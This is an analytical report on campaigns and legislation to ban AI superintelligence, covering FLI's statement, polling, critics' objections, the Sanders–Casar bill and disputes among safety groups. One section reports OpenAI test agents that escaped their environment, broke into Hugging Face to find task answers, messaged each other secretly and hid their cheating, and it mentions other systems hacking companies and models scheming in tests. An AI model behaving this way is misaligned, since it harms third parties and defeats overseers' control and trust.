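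FLI defines superintelligence only in the statement's preamble, as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), a web copy of the launch press release, uses a lower threshold of "most cognitive tasks". FLI names no enforcer, sets no end date, and does not say whether the ban would apply worldwide or when work on an ordinary model becomes development of superintelligence.

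Signatories could therefore read the sentence differently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. In the same press release, Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said that experts "want to ban it". A Change.org petition, *Stand with Nobel Laureates and ex-Military Calling to Ban AI Superintelligence*, went further and said the experts wanted an "immediate global ban". Russell's reading is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition". His description would be fair if developers could meet the conditions soon, but hardly any signatories think they can.

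### Who signed and who did not

FLI dates the statement to 22 September 2025 in its list of open letters, so it probably spent about a month collecting the first signatures in private. The best-known scientists to sign were Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. FLI listed them alongside Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Other signatories included Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak; the former Irish president Mary Robinson; and Prince Harry and Meghan. The clergy who signed included Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, and the American evangelical leaders Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore.

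According to CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now*, FLI recruited Bannon and Beck to appeal to Trump's movement at a time when White House staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* notes that Moore was one of Trump's earliest supporters, and that David Sacks had accused an Anthropic executive of fear-mongering a week before the launch. Sacks would find it harder to dismiss Bannon or an evangelical pastor as self-interested than to dismiss a company that way.

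Tegmark told CBS that the argument had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds" until then. He wanted to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government stepped in. Beatrice Fihn, whom FLI lists among the Nobel laureates who signed, had tried this strategy before. She ran the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons when it won the 2017 Peace Prize for its work on a treaty banning the weapons. The campaign hoped to stigmatise them first and later win over the states that had them. The treaty came into force in 2021, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

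Famous signatories brought the 30-word statement coverage on Fox, CNBC and CBS and in the Guardian, which it would probably not have received if only computer scientists had signed it. Celebrity signatures are not evidence that superintelligence is dangerous, however, and some celebrities had other concerns. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes "zillions of dollars serving ads", and said that this was what technology companies meant by superintelligence. FLI's definition does not concern advertising.

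No head of a leading AI company signed. AiNews' *Coalition Calls for Ban on Superintelligent AI Development Amid Safety Fears* called their absence notable. Several had signed the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk. Tegmark wrote to the chief executives of all the major American developers but did not expect them to sign, because he thought each was too afraid of being overtaken. Elon Musk had signed FLI's pause letter in 2023 while quietly founding his own AI company.

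Some less senior people did sign. Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* mentions Emad Mostaque, who founded the image-generation company Stability AI, and an unspecified number of researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The researchers matter more than the celebrities because they know how companies build these systems and were publicly opposing their employers' plans. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who works in Beijing, may matter more than any of them, because a ban would need China's participation.

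### How the count grew

Reporters gave different totals on the first day. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories, and The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) counted more than 800. Nolan's *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI* (2025) already reported more than 1,000 that morning. FLI had approached most of these early signatories. Once anyone could sign, the total passed 15,000 the same day. It was over 50,000 when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* covered the statement, and almost 65,000 by the end of October.

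The Future of Life Institute's list of open letters shows 134,015 signatures for the statement in a copy made on or after 24 March 2026, so about half had come in the first ten days. An undated copy of the statement's own page, presumably from late 2025, shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

FLI checks email addresses and filters out duplicates, so most of the signatures are probably real. The list is notable for who signed it, since 134,015 signatures is not many for a worldwide appeal with this much publicity. In comparison, the UK Parliament considers a debate on any petition that 100,000 people in Britain sign, and several petitions reach that number every year.

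### The poll

FLI also commissioned a poll and published the results three days before the launch. The communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents read a description of "Superhuman AI" much like FLI's definition of superintelligence. They also read that supporters expected enormous benefits, that critics warned of extreme risks, and that many researchers thought AI could go from expert level to superhuman within months or even weeks.

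The table shows their views on how companies should develop both kinds of AI. It combines Bryson Gillette's groupings with the more detailed figures in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) and in Transformer's article.

| Opinion | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 17% | 30% |
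| Develop it only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe | 40% | 34% |
| Something in between | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

FLI added together the first two figures for superhuman AI and reported that 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it was safe. Nearly half of that group had said it should never be developed. These respondents agree with the statement's prohibition but reject its conditions for lifting it, and their opposition would make strong public buy-in difficult to reach.

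Tegmark's summary, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", is misleading. He seems to have subtracted from 100 the 5% who wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. His 95% therefore includes people who were unsure, people with views in between, and the roughly 11% who were happy with normal business processes, which arguably describes what companies were doing better than "as quickly as possible" does. Still, about four times as many people opposed developing superhuman AI under present conditions as supported it.

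Respondents who did well on a quiz about what AI can already do were more likely to be opposed (72%) than those who did badly (49%), so the opposition does not come mainly from ignorance. By contrast, 52% of respondents who work in AI supported unrestricted development.

Other answers in the survey suggest that all its percentages should be treated with some care. When asked about reasons not to develop superhuman AI, 66% of respondents said the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason and 23% said it was a bad one. Some of the 23% may have thought extinction too far-fetched to count, but others had probably been confused by the negatives in the question. Most respondents had presumably never thought about superhuman AI before reading Bryson Gillette's description of it a few minutes earlier. A description that mentioned inspectors in data centres or a Chinese programme might have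 changed many of their answers. 59% also thought that competing with other countries was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, which is the argument that opponents of a ban use most.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), which was not produced for a campaign, gives a less dramatic picture. It reports that American adults have mixed views about the implications of AI. Such views are compatible with firm opposition to superintelligence, because someone can like a chatbot and still not want a machine that is smarter than everyone. FLI's statement depends on that distinction. But people with mixed views are also easier for companies to win over than Tegmark's 95% would be.

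FLI's second poll, *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), asked 1,004 likely voters in February to choose between pairs of opposing statements. More than eight in ten chose human oversight of AI and rejected "fast-and-loose" development. The result is inconclusive because very few people would choose any kind of development described that way.

### Vagueness, power and consensus

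Zvi Mowshowitz, who had signed the statement, collected the main objections in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* within days of the launch, when it had 32,214 signatures. The most persistent critic was Dean Ball, a former White House staffer now at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly, and said that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". He argued that only a global authority could stop every country from building superintelligence, and that an authority that strong would itself be dangerous. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

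Scott Alexander defended vague statements, arguing that people first learn that many others share a concern, and then somebody works out a plan. He also asked why the authority Ball imagined would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark argued that campaigners were right to want child labour banned before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to enforce than a ban on superintelligence.

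Ball is right about that, and a more important difference is that a ban on child labour does good in proportion to how widely it works, while a ban on superintelligence that works in only half the world may do none. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills, and it helped those children even though others went on working elsewhere, as millions still do. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can't leave enforcement for later in the same way.

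MIRI soon supplied the missing details in its Agreement, which it presented as one form the prohibition could take. This supports Alexander's view that plans follow statements. It also supports Ball's view, because the Agreement would give America and China so much power over everyone else.

Another reply to Ball was that countries often ban unsafe technologies without any central power. Dozens have national laws against human cloning, for example. But cloning people gives a country no advantage over its rivals, so countries lose little by banning it.

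Ball's most interesting objection was to the conditions. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had been "we shouldn't do this ever". This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed that FLI added the conditions to win over people like Ball. Ball's point makes sense, because nobody needs to study how to build superintelligence safely under a permanent ban, whereas a conditional ban can end only if somebody does that research. Much of the research on making powerful AI safe also makes AI more powerful, so someone would have to decide, project by project, what to allow.

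Mowshowitz thought the policy would have little effect for years on anyone who, like Krishnan, believed superintelligence was far away, because he took it to cover only work with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. In a follow-up, *AI 140*, he mocked critics who say that because nobody knows how to ban superintelligence safely, companies should build it without knowing how to do that safely either. That is a fair reply to critics who offer no third option, but Ball offers one, which is to make practical improvements step by step. He is not complacent about the technology, and told Robert Wiblin in an interview that some form of superintelligence would very likely arrive in under 20 years. But he also thinks democratic governments are meant to react to events. That works if AI fails in small ways first, as it did several times in 2026, but not if the first serious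 failure leaves no chance to react.

Some readers doubted that anyone could meet the conditions. One asked whether any technology "from fire to the printing press" ever had, since new inventions usually cause a moral panic, and suspected the conditions were an excuse to suppress AI more or less for ever. Genetic engineering is a partial counterexample. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain gene-splicing experiments, and the next year a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume. Those biologists could test the danger in a sealed laboratory with weakened bacteria, though, and there may be no safe way to test a superintelligence.

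Other signatories thought FLI had asked for too little. One argued in the comments on Mowshowitz's post that the statement should also have covered AGI, because anyone who had AI as capable as a person could make it superhuman by adding hardware or running more copies. Another reader replied that there was not yet enough agreement to ask for that. There might have been enough, at least among the public, since 57% opposed expert-level AI under present conditions, according to Bryson Gillette's figures. Nate Soares of MIRI would also have written a different statement, but he signed to avoid a quarrel over small differences.

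Mowshowitz worried about a backlash too. He thought that FLI's 2023 letter had done lasting harm because opponents still used it to mock anyone who raised the dangers of AI. Krishnan's "Stop AI" label was an attempt to do the same with the new statement. Ball and Tegmark debated a ban at length in November 2025 on a show hosted by Liron Shapira. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, they also discussed liability law and the risks of one country stopping alone.

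### What campaigns and legislators did with it

Legislators have been more cautious about the statement than campaigners. Several British and European parliamentarians signed at the launch, and seven former members of the US Congress had signed by the end of October. Mowshowitz lists Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, among the signatories, but FLI's newsletter does not mention any sitting member of Congress. Beyer's comment asked developers and policymakers to "consider the potential danger" of superintelligence, a weaker request than a ban. Some of the statement's backers later supported Sanders and Casar's bill.

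FLI moved on to broader demands. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for state and federal AI safety rules, and in March it announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies to protect families from harmful AI companion apps. That month it also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on keeping humans in charge of AI, along with ControlAI, PauseAI, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Merve Hickok's Center for AI and Digital Policy also endorsed it, despite her complaint about the money behind AI safety. Most of these backers are organisations, which can mobilise their members and keep lobbying for years, while a prince's signature brings only brief news coverage.

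Other groups have copied the format. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* asks people to sign a statement calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Its leaders are online video makers who together have more than 300 million subscribers. The campaign collects postcodes to send each signature to the signer's representative, and the Center for AI Safety has promised to deliver the names to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

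World leaders discussed superintelligence at the United Nations in September 2026. On FLI's behalf, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, but wanted practical solutions. Four days later, FLI's policy director responded to a joint statement by heads of state. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, Brakel (2026) made the much more specific request that governments and the public press companies to rely less heavily on AI to build better AI. This is narrower than a ban on superintelligence, but a company could begin to comply the next day, without anyone first agreeing on what superintelligence is.

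## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress

On 3 September 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and stop work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. It is stricter than FLI's statement, which set out a principle and left the details for later. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

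### The breach of Hugging Face

The sponsors' main evidence was an incident that became public in July. During an OpenAI safety exercise, more than a thousand AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, got out of the test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models and data, to look for the answers to their assignment. Axios reported that the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

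Bernie Sanders's Senate office gave more detail in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The agents had got onto the internet on their own and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages. One agent was excited to discover "a shared message board", and another wrote "Sacrifice rational." OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The office picked three messages out of tens of thousands, presumably the most alarming, so they are a poor guide to the rest. The delay is more worrying, because a company can't shut down agents it doesn't know are loose.

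Anthropic and Meta had also acknowledged that their systems had hacked into other companies. The office cited these admissions alongside the companies' promises. Meta and OpenAI had said in 2025 that they would stop development if a system became too capable for them to run safely, and Anthropic had said something similar in 2023. But they had promised only to pause until their safeguards caught up, and none had offered to give up superintelligence permanently.

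The breach is better evidence for rules on containment than for a permanent ban, because the agents were cheating on a test and a more secure test environment might have stopped them. The breach does help the case for a ban indirectly, since it shows that a leading company can lose track of systems much weaker than a superintelligence. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, drew a narrower lesson. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Hawley planned a subcommittee investigation and sent Sam Altman 16 questions about the attack.

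### A definition that moved

In his announcement, Sanders described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human". The summary that he and Casar published also covered systems that only matched humans, or that could easily be modified to do so. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, Astra would probably have met the summary's definition of superintelligence.

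The sponsors had raised the threshold by the time they introduced the full bill on 23 September. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system now has to outperform humans in most domains or tasks, or be able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. By contrast, the only test in ControlAI's UK draft is whether a system could seriously damage national security by defeating the British authorities, with no comparison to people.

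"Most domains" still leaves room for argument. A model might outperform the average adult at most written work but lose to the best specialist in every field, and a court would have to decide which of them to compare it with. Nobody could safely test whether a system could destroy humanity. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, written about such bans in general, argues that regulators have to act before the harm occurs and should therefore ban concrete precursors with precise thresholds, as nuclear treaties did. Sanders and Casar try to ban precursors, but their bill doesn't set such thresholds.

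### Traits that today's models already have

The bill would ban any system that shows any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to get around restrictions and hack into computers, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that nobody could develop, fund, deploy or possess such a system.

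When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they complained that today's models can already hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. By their own account, leading companies already have systems that the bill would outlaw. The libertarian magazine Reason objects that the bill punishes companies for what a system could do rather than for any harm it has done, but countries regulate explosives and nuclear material on the same principle. The breadth of the bill's list of banned traits is a bigger problem. The list includes deceiving humans, and any model that schemes in a laboratory test, as leading models did for Apollo Research in 2024, may well have that trait.

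A ban on possession would also affect more than the AI companies. A university that had downloaded a free model to study its hacking skills could be breaking the law. Owners could comply by having dangerous capabilities removed under the new department's supervision, but it would be hard to remove a model's ability to break into computers without also removing much of its ability to protect them.

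### The pause and the new department

The pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, ten times the cap in MIRI's Agreement. It would start immediately and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Casar stressed that the pause would not stop all AI, and he was enthusiastic about possible medical breakthroughs.

Companies often gain when a regulator is slow to write its rules, but under the act they could not train large models until the rules were finished. They would want the department to open quickly, and a president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving jobs empty. Few federal agencies are ever fully staffed, so the department's lawyers might have to decide how many vacancies are too many. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, created after the 2008 financial crisis, took a year to open and longer to get a director, and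 frontier AI experts are harder to hire than mortgage experts.

Companies could meanwhile keep training models just below the threshold. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which developers need a third as much computation each year as the year before to get the same result. If this continues, a run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations two years from now would be as good as one of about 8 × 10²⁵ today. A pause that long would therefore be much less effective, although the ban on precursor traits would still apply to the resulting models.

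After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The cabinet-level department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and take scientific advice from a board of independent AI experts.

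It would also supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence. This would require deleting every copy of the model, which is possible if the copies are on one company's servers but not if somebody has posted the model online. The clause makes sense for a system that meets the legal definition and still obeys its owners, but it would be useless against the kind of superintelligence that MIRI describes, which would prevent anyone from deleting it.

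Anyone who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", in which the government dissolves it. Sanders and Casar compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because AI developers, unlike people who build a bomb, often learn what a model can do only after training it. The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so developers who ignored an obvious risk could not defend themselves by saying that the model's abilities surprised them.

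The United States would seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere, working with allies and using export controls. The new department would work on this with the State Department. Neither the ban nor the pause would depend on other countries' agreement.

The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause on everything above a certain size. ControlAI's UK draft has no general pause, but it would let the home secretary stop a particular company's work for six months at a time. Sanders and Casar may lose some support by combining the two measures, since a legislator who wants to ban superintelligence may not want to halt the next ordinary model.

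### Who had a hand in it

The sponsors named no outside group as author or supporter in their announcement. Cappelletti reports that employees of AI companies and other experts endorsed the bill, and quotes two of the employees. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and objected that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking in a personal capacity, thought existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. Scholz supported a ban "for the foreseeable future", whereas the bill's ban would be permanent.

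There is better evidence that campaigners influenced Sanders than that they drafted his bill. Yudkowsky and Soares briefed him early in the year. In March he introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a safety law. That bill opens by citing warnings about AI, including FLI's 2023 pause letter and its Statement on Superintelligence. In September, after announcing the ban, he held a private briefing for colleagues. The scheduled speakers included Max Tegmark of FLI, Geoffrey Hinton, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

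The bill's wording also suggests MIRI's influence. It describes a system able to "plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity", which is very close to the definition in both of MIRI's draft treaties. The September summary mentioned only disempowerment, so the final text is closer to MIRI's. However, congressional staff could have copied a published definition without speaking to anyone at MIRI, and similar phrases circulate among people who worry about this risk.

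The case that ControlAI helped draft the bill is weaker still. Its staff had briefed more than 90 congressional offices by the spring, and its proposals also treat hacking and automated AI research as precursors to superintelligence. But ControlAI publicised its authorship of the UK bill, and it would have had the same reason to do so in Washington if it had written this one. It also opposes a moratorium on data centres, which Sanders had proposed six months earlier. The evidence supports shared ideas and, in MIRI's case, direct persuasion, but not joint drafting.

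### Objections

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, rejected the bill on the day of the announcement (ITIF, 2026). Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that AI's benefits are already tangible while many of the worst risks "remain speculative", and that China would carry on and take a decisive lead. He wanted safety research to continue alongside the development of more capable systems.

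By July a company had lost control of its agents, which made it harder to call the risks speculative, though extinction remained a prediction. The point about China is stronger. If Scher and colleagues' estimate of six months is right, a Chinese company would probably catch up before the new department opened. Castro also said that a Chinese lead would do nothing to eliminate the underlying risks. If those risks are serious, that is an argument for a treaty rather than for continuing development. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry had objected to a compulsory pause without an international agreement. He answered that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk.

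OpenAI was asking Congress for something milder. It emailed congressional offices on 9 September, urging them to pass "foundational" safety legislation, and said it would support global standards even if they slowed progress.

President Trump opposes this approach. He attacked a "globalist scheme to control" AI at the United Nations the day before the bill came out, and said that whoever won the AI race would win overall. Cappelletti quotes Sanders as replying that Trump has "very little understanding" of the issue and worries mainly about the economic effects of slowing down. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate with Xi Jinping, as Ronald Reagan had with Mikhail Gorbachev.

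Some people who worry about superintelligence also had reservations about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but said that "a more measured approach is necessary". Three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi, so he apparently did not object to strong measures as such. Other critics think that talk of doom is itself hype for the industry, and that lawmakers should deal with what AI is doing to people now.

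Narrower proposals already existed. Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a programme at the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI. In September 2026 the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, were negotiating a safety bill with what Klobuchar called "commonsense guardrails". They were prompted mainly by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. According to LaCasse, people close to the talks saw the bill as the only realistic chance of a safety law before the midterm elections.

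### Prospects after the midterms

Sanders's bill is now S. 5493 in the Senate, and Casar sponsors it in the House. In early September, before its text was released, Forkast (2026) noted that the bill had no cosponsors and called it a "legislative marker", a way to state a position. Cappelletti gave it "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

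Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take over in January 2027. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce this one. Most legislation needs 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto the bill if it passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Unless Trump changes his mind, a ban is very unlikely to become law before he leaves office in January 2029.

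The new House majority can create a select committee on AI without the president's signature. Before the election, Democrats Ted Lieu and Bill Foster were pressing for one with subpoena power, and their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was reportedly open to it. Members of the committees that already oversee AI may resist giving up jurisdiction. Hearings under subpoena could establish how OpenAI failed to notice its own agents' activity for nearly two weeks, and would give the campaigners a larger audience than private briefings do.

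Casar has already started to seek a narrower bill. In November he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement), a day after the evaluator METR published an assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because Anthropic was using AI in its own research. Casar then told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against this practice would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans.

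The existing bill would help him little, since it mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. Banning anything that "greatly" accelerates research would leave courts to decide whether doubling its speed is enough. The human sign-off that ControlAI's UK draft requires would be easier to enforce. Leading AI companies would probably fight a skinny bill harder than the ban on superintelligence, because it would restrict work they do every day, while nobody has built superintelligence.

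## Whether the campaigns blur the line between pause advocates and insiders

Casar's new target, AI that builds better AI, also worries the head of Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Casar, a congressman who wants to outlaw superintelligence, and Anthropic, a company competing to build the most powerful AI, now agree about one of the dangers, which makes it harder to separate pause advocates from insiders.

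The table compares the main campaigns with PauseAI, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), Anthropic and a newer group. The AI Futures Project is a small nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who signed FLI's statement. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a plan called Plan A for delaying superintelligence until 2040.

| Group | What it asks for | Of whom | Method | How openly it names extinction | Ties to AI companies |
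|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Regulation in its UK statement; a ban in its UK bill and in Canada | Legislators | Private briefings, draft laws, paid videos | In the first sentence of its UK statement | Grew out of an AI startup; no known company money |
| MIRI | A worldwide halt, probably for decades | Above all the US and China | A book, draft treaties, briefings | In the book's title | No known company money |
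| FLI | A ban until scientists agree superintelligence is safe and the public wants it | Governments | Famous signatories, polls | Last in a list of dangers | Refuses company money |
| Sanders and Casar | A permanent ban and a temporary pause | US Congress | A bill | In the bill's definition of superintelligence | Some company employees endorsed the bill |
| PauseAI | A temporary pause in training the most powerful systems | Companies and legislators | Small lawful protests, meetings | Openly | None known |
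| AI Futures Project | A joint US-Chinese slowdown | Both governments | Detailed scenarios, policy proposals | Openly, with percentages | Its leader used to work at OpenAI |
| CAIS | In 2023, that extinction be a global priority; later, policies to keep the US ahead | Governments | Public statements, lobbying | In its 2023 statement | Company heads signed that statement |
| Anthropic | Compulsory testing and slower progress, but no halt | The US government and rival companies | Essays, proposed laws | As an extreme possibility | Builds frontier models |

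Groups fall on different sides of the line between pause advocates and insiders depending on what is compared. Their methods, for example, overlap. Transformer describes ControlAI's strategy as an "inside game", but finds ControlAI as critical of the established safety organisations as the street protesters are. PauseAI lobbies too. One of its members wrote in February 2026 that the German branch had spoken to at least three members of parliament that month, and that a former co-leader of the branch now worked for ControlAI. PauseAI had also briefed several members of the European Parliament and given them a draft resolution. CAIS hired the podcast host John Sherman in 2025 to engage the public, but soon parted ways with him after learning that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risks.

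Warning of extinction doesn't separate the camps either. The company heads who signed CAIS's one-sentence statement in 2023 named extinction but asked for no policy, while FLI asks for a prohibition and mentions extinction last. Amodei wrote in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in extreme cases AI's misbehaviour "could even threaten humanity itself".

Ties to AI companies are the best, though imperfect, predictor of what a group demands. No organisation that builds frontier models, or relies on companies for access to them, asks for a ban. But the AI Futures Project is independent and doesn't ask for one either, and employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed a ban that their employers do not support. The labels "pause advocate" and "insider" combine several questions (what to ask for, how to ask, whether to mention extinction, how closely to associate with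 the companies), and a group's answer to one is a poor guide to its answers to the rest.

### Alfour's charge that insiders kept quiet

In a February 2026 essay, Gabriel Alfour distinguishes people who tell lawmakers that AI could kill everyone from people who believe it could but talk about other things.

Alfour divides ControlAI's work into four steps: getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them to care, and getting them to act. He says ControlAI mostly skips the third, because people already want to stay alive and only need to be told that they might die. He thinks the safety organisations act as if persuasion were the hard part, and so worry about looking respectable. One reader found this hard to believe, because many important people had already read Yudkowsky and Soares's book and little had changed. Later events partly support the reader. British ministers heard the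 case all year and still refused a ban, though September's letter suggests that some MPs and peers were persuaded.

Alfour's main accusation in the essay is that people who fear extinction choose work that avoids telling the public and its representatives about the danger. An investor can put money into Anthropic, an engineer can join an AI company's safety team or an organisation that tests models, a policy specialist can join a think tank that hardly ever mentions extinction to officials, and a donor can fund any of these. Alfour grants that each choice is defensible on its own, but he calls the overall pattern "the Spectre". He thinks nobody planned it, and that it grew out of fear of seeming extreme, a taste for clever schemes, and the many friendships and financial ties between the safety community and the AI companies. He says donors have often asked him why ControlAI doesn't do something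 less problematic.

The claim about respectability has independent support. In mid-2026 the head of a French think tank that briefs officials about AI described a joint submission to an international consultation. About ten organisations had drafted it, and most of them privately took catastrophic risks seriously. The final text named no particular risk, not even cyber-attacks, because the drafters feared that officials would object to one and stop reading. The think tank hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission. Its head also admitted that the think tank had once removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional. This admission is better evidence than Alfour's essay because the think tank's head gains nothing by making it.

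The same think tank searched the 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. About 7% raised something like loss of control, and fewer than 1% discussed extinction or anything close to it. This is weaker evidence of self-censorship, since most of the organisations that wrote in presumably never believed AI might kill everyone.

The part about company ties has much less support. The drafters of the joint submission were afraid of losing officials' attention, and Alfour gives no example of a group that kept quiet to please an AI company. Silence can also come from honest doubt. One reader of the essay found the arguments that AI could cause extinction solid, but kept wondering whether most people were right to consider the view absurd. The same reader disliked the control over hardware, software and privacy that a halt would require, and could not get enthusiastic about a policy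 that seemed merely the least bad. Alfour's theory doesn't account for such people, and there are probably many of them.

### Evaluators, deepfakes and the duty to speak

The critic who disputed the value of ControlAI's signatures also defended the people Alfour was attacking. The critic agreed that experts were wrong if they had told ControlAI to campaign about deepfakes instead of extinction. But the critic considered the question still open if they had recommended more support for AISI and better testing of models instead of an immediate moratorium. The critic had found one speech by Ben Lake about superintelligence, which relied heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, the sort of evaluator that Alfour considered a distraction.

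ControlAI's staff use Apollo's findings in their own briefings. Another reader went further, arguing that years of failed attempts to make AI safe help anyone calling for a halt, because without them the companies could say that nobody had tried very hard yet. On this view, a physicist should probably study how models work, an economist should study AI's effects on jobs and growth, and people who speak well should meet politicians.

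This is a good answer to the claim that other approaches don't work, but it doesn't show that enough people were meeting politicians. Apollo published its results in 2024, and García Martínez was still surprising parliamentarians with them long afterwards.

The critics also pointed to ControlAI's own history. In its early days it ran short campaigns on several subjects, including the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the EU's AI Act and deepfakes. The deepfake campaign's page warned that anyone with internet access could imitate you from a single photograph or ten seconds of your voice. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the argument took place, called the campaign misleading. He said it relied on cherry-picked statistics and greatly exaggerated the problem. He also guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith and cared about deepfakes mainly as a way to slow AI down.

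Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. He said the arguments were in a separate report, that fake sexual images of real people are a moral priority for most of the public, and that Habryka had never made the case to him at the time. Outsiders can check the statistics but not the motive, though Alfour writes in his essay that ControlAI took on such campaigns "to get things going funding-wise", before it had the money to work on extinction alone. Other organisations could give the same reason for working on their own easier subjects. Alfour's answer is that ControlAI felt this temptation itself and has since escaped it. That is fair, but it is also a reason to be more charitable to people who haven't.

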